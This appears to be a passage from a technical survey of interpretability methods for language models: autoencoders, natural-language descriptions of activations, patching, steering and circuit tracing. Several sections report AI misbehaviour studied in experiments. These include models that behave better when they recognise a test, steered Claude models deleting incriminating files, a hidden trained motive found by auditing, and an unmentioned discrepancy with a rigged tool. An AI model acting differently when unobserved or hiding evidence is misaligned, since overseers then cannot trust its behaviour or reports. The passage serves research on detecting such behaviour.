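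A more basic check is to look for features in a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the weights of image classifiers to test saliency maps, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They randomised the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights, then trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for the autoencoders' units scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

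Random networks can produce units with good labels because text is already structured. A random network still turns each occurrence of a word into a similar vector, so an autoencoder can find a unit for "Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about days. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores dropped to near chance. They also found that units in later layers of the trained models tended to be active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while units in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The scores did not reflect this difference. A good label is therefore weak evidence of learned computation, though the finding doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless.

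Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In some versions they fixed the units' directions at random values or kept them close to their random starting points, and in another they fixed the encoder. These autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well the copy matches the activation | 0.85 | 0.79 |
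| How well labels predict when units are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single units match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing units edits the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders could still learn a good deal. In the least restricted version, training could move each direction until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8, and so determine up to 36% of its squared length. But if the fully trained units were close to the model's real features, we would expect a larger gap between the two kinds of autoencoder.

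The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct most activations well without having a unit for a rare but dangerous feature, which is a serious limitation for anyone looking for one.

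### Describing an activation in sentences

A person or another model still has to interpret a list of active units. Researchers have tried training language models to answer questions about activations directly, using examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't need known answers. The method works like a sparse autoencoder, but with a written description in place of the units.

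The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that a description from which somebody can recover the activation must contain information about it.

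The researchers train both copies together. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more probable, while the reconstructor learns to reproduce the original activation more closely from the same descriptions. Because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text behind each activation. They asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, and they acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases.

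The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. This fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of all training. At 0.7, the reconstructor's squared error is 30% of the squared error from always guessing the average.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two copies could learn to use words with other than their ordinary meanings. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The researchers also ran five tests in which they knew some of what an activation should contain. Descriptions became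 more informative during training in all five, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

The method did better than other tools in an auditing game, in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with access to the method's descriptions but not the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits, while agents without the descriptions succeeded in less than 3%.

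The descriptions helped explain one of Opus 4.6's outputs during testing. Researchers had the model solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubted that it had planned to deceive the user. Tracing the computation with a separate method also showed that the earlier result influenced the answer more than the tool's output did.

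### False claims in the descriptions

The verbaliser's descriptions also contain made-up details. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a rabbit, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from the text, but the phrase was not there. For a passage about Korean historical records, another description referred to a specific source that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such false claims were common and that further training did not make them rarer.

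False claims were usually related to the text, and claims about its general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

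These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the text with the text itself. A claim that the model "suspects" something can't be checked this way, and nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for such claims. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could infer a plausible thought from the subject matter even if the activation contained no sign of it. The same kind of confabulation affects a model's explanations of its own answers, although the reconstruction loss somewhat discourages it in the verbaliser.

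Like self-reports, systems that answer questions about activations are sensitive to wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift these systems' scores by 10% in either direction. The verbaliser, however, gets the same prompt every time, so when it mentions Russian, it is not responding to a question about Russian.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

In the shutdown experiments, changing the prompt could not show whether Gemini behaved as it did because it recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such recognition in the activations of Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description for each token. They counted a response as showing signs of recognition if a grading model found that any of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation.

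On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, 26% of responses showed such signs. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to let the company train on them. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Someone reading only its written reasoning would therefore have thought that it almost never recognised one.

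Part of the gap between 26% and 1% could come from the kind of task, since most people on claude.ai don't ask for repairs to a large program. Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its programming tool, is a closer comparison. In that sample, 2 of 50 transcripts showed signs of recognition, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. That 4% rate is still far below 26%, though a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%.

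The percentages are also hard to interpret because a response counts if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If the verbaliser and grader wrongly flagged 0.5% of descriptions at random, they would flag about 22% of responses. The low rate on user traffic shows that random errors are not that common there, but errors may be more common on text that looks like a benchmark. The phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as recognition, but a model can represent a problem's format as familiar without representing the situation as a test.

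The researchers therefore also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The signs of recognition became less frequent or stayed the same in all 11, though several differences were small enough to be chance. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the activations, or subtracting it, also moved the measure in the expected direction.

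These results support using the measure to compare evaluations. They don't show that on 26% of problems the model believed it was being tested, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the figure that way. The measure can also underestimate how often the model recognizes a test. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the measure picked up fewer signs of recognition than appeared in the model's written reasoning, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

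### Words the model is ready to use

Running a verbaliser on every token of a long conversation takes a lot of compute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a method that takes less, called the Jacobian lens. It translates an activation into a ranked list of single tokens that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

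The method starts by measuring how a tiny change to the activation h in one layer would change the final vector at the same position and at later ones. A matrix of rates, called a Jacobian, describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues average the matrix over many positions in 1,000 texts to get J, and then compute

softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the matrix that turns a final vector into token scores. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly to the activation, which works less well in earlier layers. The averaging is important because the effect in a single text would show only how the model used the activation there. The average shows what the activation disposes the model to say across many contexts.

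Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". On 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

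Gurnee and colleagues found that these representations make up a small part of the model's activity but strongly affect what it can report and reason about. About 25 of the lens's directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers suppressed the most active directions, the model could still write fluently and answer many multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on problems with an unstated step fell to near zero. They compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when the brain shares it among many processes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

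The lens has obvious limitations. It can show "prompt" and "injection" as separate words but has no entry for the attack called prompt injection. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's output is mostly unreadable, and the researchers also can't interpret some lists in later layers.

### Information that is present but unused

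One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments distinguishes whether information is present in a model from whether the model uses it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with different tasks, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all of them. They then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

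The representation that the lens detected did not keep the model writing in Spanish. To continue in Spanish, the model must have had information about the language in some other form. Someone who read "Spanish" in the activations and saw Spanish in the output would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the detected representation was responsible.

Most of what a probe detects can also have little influence of its own on the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues built probe directions for unstated steps such as "China" by comparing average activations, then split each direction into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the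 first part in later layers.

A reading can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers for the line length appeared in the lens until the researchers asked how long the lines were. If "test" or "deception" did not appear in the lens, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model had not represented it.

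A successful reading shows that an activation contained information about a property, provided the method passes checks such as control tasks and comparisons with random networks. It doesn't show that this information caused the output. For example, the signs of recognition on SWE-bench Verified don't show whether Opus 4.6 would have written different code if it had taken the problems for ordinary work. Testing that requires changing the representation and comparing the code the model then writes with the original.

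## Changing internal states to test what causes an output

Reading a model's activations isn't enough to show what causes an output. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in 90% of runs where a feature for "this is a test" is active, and in 60% of runs where it isn't. The feature might cause refusals. But if test prompts also tend to contain more blatant requests, that difference could produce the same figures even if the feature had no effect on refusals.

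To tell these possibilities apart, researchers run the same prompts again and switch the feature off during the forward pass. This is an intervention, and in the notation of causal inference it measures

P(refusal | do(feature = 0)),

where "do" means that somebody set the value instead of waiting for it to occur. If the model still refuses 90% of the test-like prompts, the refusals probably didn't depend on the feature. If the rate falls to 70%, the feature contributed to some of them. Rewriting the prompt can't isolate the feature in this way, because a new word can change nearly every activation that comes after it.

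### Replacing one activation

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. For example, zero ablation can set an attention head's output to zero. But later components may rely on the head's average output. If one of the numbers in that output is usually near 5, replacing it with zero may disrupt the model even when the head carries no information about the task. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over many prompts, which removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps what they share.

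Ablation can still remove too much. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations contain information about the landmark, but also about the language of the sentence and the fact that it states a location. Activation patching lets researchers change one of these while controlling for the others, by copying in an activation from a run on a different prompt. An activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, while one from an Italian translation of the original prompt changes the language.

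The procedure takes three runs. In an example from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the model first processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers save its activations. They then run a corrupted prompt, which names the Colosseum instead. Finally, they run the corrupted prompt again but replace one component's activation with the saved one. A common measure is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", from which they calculate

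normalised effect = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5, so restoring this one activation recovered half of the change between the two prompts. An effect of 0 means the patch left the difference unchanged, and a negative effect means it moved the output further towards "Rome".

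Some researchers measure the probability of the correct answer instead, but Zhang and Nanda warn that this can hide components that make that answer less likely. Suppose restoring such a component moves the score difference from −5 to −6. If the two cities are the only options, the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.7% to 0.2%. This drop is easy to overlook because the probability was already low.

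### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these tests denoising and noising, and show that they can give opposite results. Suppose a component C uses the outputs of two earlier components, A and B, to produce the right answer.

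| How C works | Restoring A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupting A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| C needs either A or B | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

Someone who ran only one of the tests could therefore miss A altogether.

A positive result can also mislead, because a component that restores the output may depend on others that the test misses. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word (noising) breaks the completion, so all four are necessary. Restoring clean activations one at a time in a corrupted run (denoising) identifies only the neuron, because restoring the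 head still leaves "Peace" corrupted. The neuron's saved activation is enough only because it was computed in the clean run, using the information the head had copied.

Barez and colleagues apply the same terms to circuits, which are sets of connected components. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when all other components are given activations from a corrupted run. They report that small circuits rarely meet both conditions and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

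### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name an average of 3.56 higher than the other name, and scored it higher 99.3% of the time.

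One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. To test whether GPT-2 did something like this, the researchers used comparison sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none repeated, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

They then used path patching, in which a replaced activation affects only chosen later components. They first replaced each head's output with its output on the comparison sentence, letting the change affect the final scores directly but not through other heads. Doing this to any of three late heads sharply reduced the score advantage of "Mary". On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that the heads copied names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That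 name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name mover heads.

Next they looked for heads that influenced where the name movers attended, and so worked back towards the input. They found seven groups, with 26 heads in all:

| Group | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
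| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that copy to locate the first |
| S-inhibition heads | At "to", pass on this information, which reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover heads | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
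| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the name movers are disabled |

In one experiment, the duplicate token and induction heads mainly transmitted a name's position, not the name itself. When the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that changed the information about where the first "John" appeared, the right name's advantage fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8% as large.

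To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside it. The remaining heads kept 87% of the original score difference. But this is weak evidence that the circuit was complete, because a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model. The researchers therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike after the removal of random heads or whole groups of heads. But an automated search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, almost as large as the original score difference, so something outside the circuit was also contributing.

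The circuit also left out the MLPs, which the researchers otherwise kept running. When they disabled every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. They explained how heads move information about names between positions, but not what the MLPs do to that information.

The circuit led to a correct prediction. If GPT-2 relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about John's gift, and GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

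### Backup heads and the choice of comparison

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. Anyone relying on ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered, although path patching had shown that they strongly affected the output in normal use. The researchers suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, had caused the model to learn to compensate.

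Heimersheim and Nanda note that other components usually compensate only partly for a removed one. They cite a later study, by McGrath and colleagues, in which backup components replaced about 70% of what was lost. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the score difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. An ablation test would still detect the head, but make it appear less than a third as important as it is.

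Zhang and Nanda repeated the search with a simpler method, patching one head at a time, and found that the result depended on how they corrupted the prompt. They either replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which gives another ordinary sentence, or added random noise to the vector for "John". When they measured the effect on probability, they found one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads with the name swap, but no name movers and only two S-inhibition heads with the noise. Every head they found was already in the circuit, so the results don't contradict Wang and colleagues, but neither version would have recovered the circuit on its own.

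The noise also made one duplicate token head appear to harm the model's performance, although earlier evidence indicated that it helps. The head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, probably because the noisy vector was unlike anything the model had processed in training. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with similar ones instead of adding noise.

Zhang and Nanda's results also affect a well-known claim by Meng and colleagues, who had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL, a larger model, recalls facts mainly in MLPs in its early-middle layers. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject of the sentence with a similar one, the peak in the measured effect at those layers was much weaker. Across their tests, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as word replacement did. They did not conclude that the original peak was an illusion, and in some arithmetic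 tasks word replacement gave the sharper result.

Even a good replacement reveals only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for one. A component with no effect in this experiment may still be essential to the answer.

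### Steering evaluation awareness in Claude

Steering, which Lindsey used to inject concepts, adds a direction to an activation instead of replacing it:

h′ = h + λv.

The vector v is a direction that researchers associate with a concept, and λ sets the strength. A positive λ strengthens the concept and a negative λ inhibits it.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* used steering to test whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them. The researchers chose 14 directions, ten from sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream", and four from pairs of prompts. For example, they subtracted the activation after "The following is a real scenario" from the one after "The following is a fictional scenario". They then inhibited one direction at a time, at every token.

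The main test consisted of 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files before a compliance check. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 stated that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made such statements significantly less common, and some also changed what the model did:

| Condition | Scenarios with misaligned actions |
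|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, ten random features | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, most of the chosen directions | 0% to 5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, the most effective directions | 8% to 9% |
| The older Sonnet 4, no steering | About 11% |

One or two misaligned actions in 100 scenarios could easily be due to chance. The highest rates are harder to explain by chance, but they are the largest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to get large effects without making the text incoherent. The rates therefore show that some of these directions can change the model's behaviour, but they don't measure how much evaluation awareness normally contributes to it.

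The random features are an important control because any large enough disturbance might make a model misbehave. They had the same length as the chosen autoencoder features and produced no misaligned actions. They are a less exact control for the directions from prompt pairs, because those directions varied in length.

The effect also depended on the scenario. In 50 tests of whether the model would sabotage research, steering raised the number of misaligned responses from zero to one or a few. In a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and when steered in some directions it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 did.

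A direction can change behaviour when researchers steer along it but have little effect in ordinary use. To check for this, Anthropic took 1,000 responses that the earlier version produced without steering. Among those that didn't mention a test, the activity of four evaluation-related features was only slightly better than chance at predicting which responses were misaligned. Natural differences in these features therefore explained little of the variation in behaviour between responses.

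Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. The model need not have planned to deceive anyone, since recognising a test might make its ethical principles more active. The steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one steered response, it deleted the files without discussing whether it should, although misaligned responses to these scenarios usually include some such discussion.

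Anthropic has since run similar tests on newer models. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering made the model more cooperative with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even when steered, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions that it is being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

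None of these experiments can show what Claude would do if it did not suspect a test, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua describes avoiding this problem by training models to act differently when they are being evaluated, so that researchers know what behaviour the steering should reveal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Hua and colleagues that such interventions can weaken evaluation-aware behaviour and make outputs more like those in deployment. This is encouraging, but behaviour that arose unintentionally may be harder to find than behaviour that was trained deliberately.

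A successful intervention also does not prove that a direction represents what its label suggests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered the open model GPT-OSS-20b with directions for scheming and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Both kinds of direction raised evaluation awareness by a similar amount. Testing only the scheming directions would have made evaluation awareness seem specifically linked to scheming.

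### Activations that the model would not produce

Steering and patching can both create activations that no ordinary prompt would. Grant and colleagues found this across a wide range of methods in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). These activations are sometimes harmless, for example when later layers ignore the unusual part. But they can also trigger pathways that are inactive in normal use, and then the output changes for a reason unrelated to how the model usually works.

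Makelov and colleagues had shown how this can happen with a tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A version with numbers makes the problem clear. Suppose a network receives a number x and computes

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals x, and only h₃ carries x to the output. The network never uses h₁, and h₂ is always zero. If we run the network on x = 1 but patch in h₃ from a run on x = 3, the output changes from 1 to 3, as it should.

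Researchers might instead patch along the direction that points equally towards h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 2 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch splits the difference equally, adding 1 to each. The activations become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1, which is also 3. The patch works perfectly, although neither h₁ nor h₂ has any influence on the output in normal use.

The paper suggests removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output, then patching again. Here that part is h₁, which leaves only h₂. Because h₂ is zero in both runs, patching it changes nothing, and the loss of the effect exposes the illusion. If most of the effect had remained, that would have been evidence of a real pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that Wu and colleagues later disputed how common such illusions are in practice.

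Software can also detect unusual activations automatically. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score responses, records the normal mean and spread of each component's activations and measures how far a patched activation lies from them. For a single number with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a patched value of 8 would be 3 standard deviations away, above the default threshold of 2. The library flags the patch as suspicious if it also has a substantial effect on the output. A flag is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the effect is false, because a real pathway can also respond strongly to an extreme value.

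Other methods try to keep activations realistic. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* mentions two. Causal scrubbing uses only activations from other real runs, and Luo and colleagues trained a model to move steered activations back towards natural ones. These methods reduce the problem but may not remove it, because an activation that was normal in one run can still be unusual when combined with the other activations in a different run.

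### When part of an activation has more effect than the whole

Researchers can also use distributed alignment search to train a direction to change the output. They adjust the direction until patching along it makes the model give the other prompt's answer. These directions often have very large effects, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the method isolates the concept well.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared patching along trained directions with copying the entire activation, which involves no training. One of their prompts was a film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", which a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to complete with "great" or "terrible". In one middle layer, copying the whole activation at the verb from a review with the opposite sentiment produced 9% of the effect of changing the whole review.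 Patching along the trained direction, only one part of that activation, produced 86%.

A part can have more effect than the whole if the other parts have the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. If the whole has an effect of 0.5 and one part has an effect of 0.9, the rest must contribute −0.4. In a normal run the parts occur together, so the model never produces the 0.9 alone. At the verb in the film review, nearly all of the excess depended on changes in attention, since it almost vanished when the researchers held attention fixed at its original values.

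Across six small models, the trained directions had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. The usual training objective rewards a larger effect without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, the two effects were close. A trained direction may therefore be useful for controlling a model, but the size of its effect partly reflects the objective used to train it.

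They also re-examined a published direction for positive and negative sentiment. It had scored 109.8% in a test where copying the whole activation scores exactly 100%. When they ran the original code on seven models, the scores ranged from 79.0% to 198.8%, and for six of the models the uncertainty range included 100%.

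## Tracing the computation from input to output

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small describes attention heads and leaves the MLPs unexplained. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which maps how features, rather than attention heads, affect each other on a single prompt.

### Replacing the MLPs

Features from a sparse autoencoder are hard to follow through an MLP. Each feature usually involves many neurons, and each neuron applies a non-linear function, so the effect of one feature on another depends on the rest of the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored using transcoders to address this problem. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, instead of copying an activation as an autoencoder does. It has many units, but only a few are active at once. Researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow the computation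 from unit to unit.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which a feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features a^ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ) and ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ.

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with autoencoders, training reduces the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty for active features. The largest of these cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

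A replacement model is a copy of the model with its MLPs swapped for the transcoder, and it only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements only on prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with at most 80% confidence. The best replacement chose the same token as the original on 50% of these prompts. Small errors in early layers also grow as later layers build on them.

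To study one prompt, the researchers therefore make two corrections. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention shares and the divisors in its rescaling steps, and hold these fixed. At each layer and token, they also add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction as an error term. This corrected version, called the local replacement model, produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would produce it with any transcoder.

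### Building the graph

With attention fixed, information moves between features only by multiplication and addition. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them on this prompt. Suppose a feature for Texas has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". Its effect is 1.0. If a feature for state capitals adds 0.9 and an error term adds 0.1, the target's total input is 2.0, and half of it comes from Texas. The target becomes active if the total exceeds its threshold.

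An attribution graph displays these effects as arrows. Its starting points are the prompt's tokens and the error terms, its end points are the likely output tokens, and the active features lie between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the parts that matter most to the output. They convert the arrows into each feature to positive shares that add up to 1, put the shares in a matrix A, and compute

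B = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term covers direct effects, the second covers effects along two-step paths, and so on. If Dallas supplies 0.5 of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 0.4 of the input to "Austin", that path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A direct arrow of 0.1 from Dallas to "Austin" would bring the total effect of Dallas on "Austin" to 0.3.

Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then group similar features by hand. In one prompt about a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to different uses of the word "digital". Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so they treated the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough for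 all the groupings they needed.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues describe these checks as coarse. They usually changed several features at once, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and kept attention fixed. They also often set features to negative values, which can create the unnatural activations discussed in the previous section.

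### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

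The graph showed both a direct path, in which features for Dallas promoted "Austin", and a longer path through Texas. In the longer path, the Dallas features activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group together promoted "Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the group of features promoting capitals barely changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group promoting capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals. In the best test, they took the California features from a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Oakland and put them in place of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento".

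If the answer had depended only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state would not have produced the capital of California. But the swap doesn't show how much that link contributes without the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues also had to inject the features for some places other than US states more strongly, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into this circuit.

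### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same model answered "95" to "calc: 36+59=". People who learned addition at school would add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, and add the tens. The graph showed two main calculations running side by side:

| Path | Steps |
|---|---|
| Approximate size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92 |
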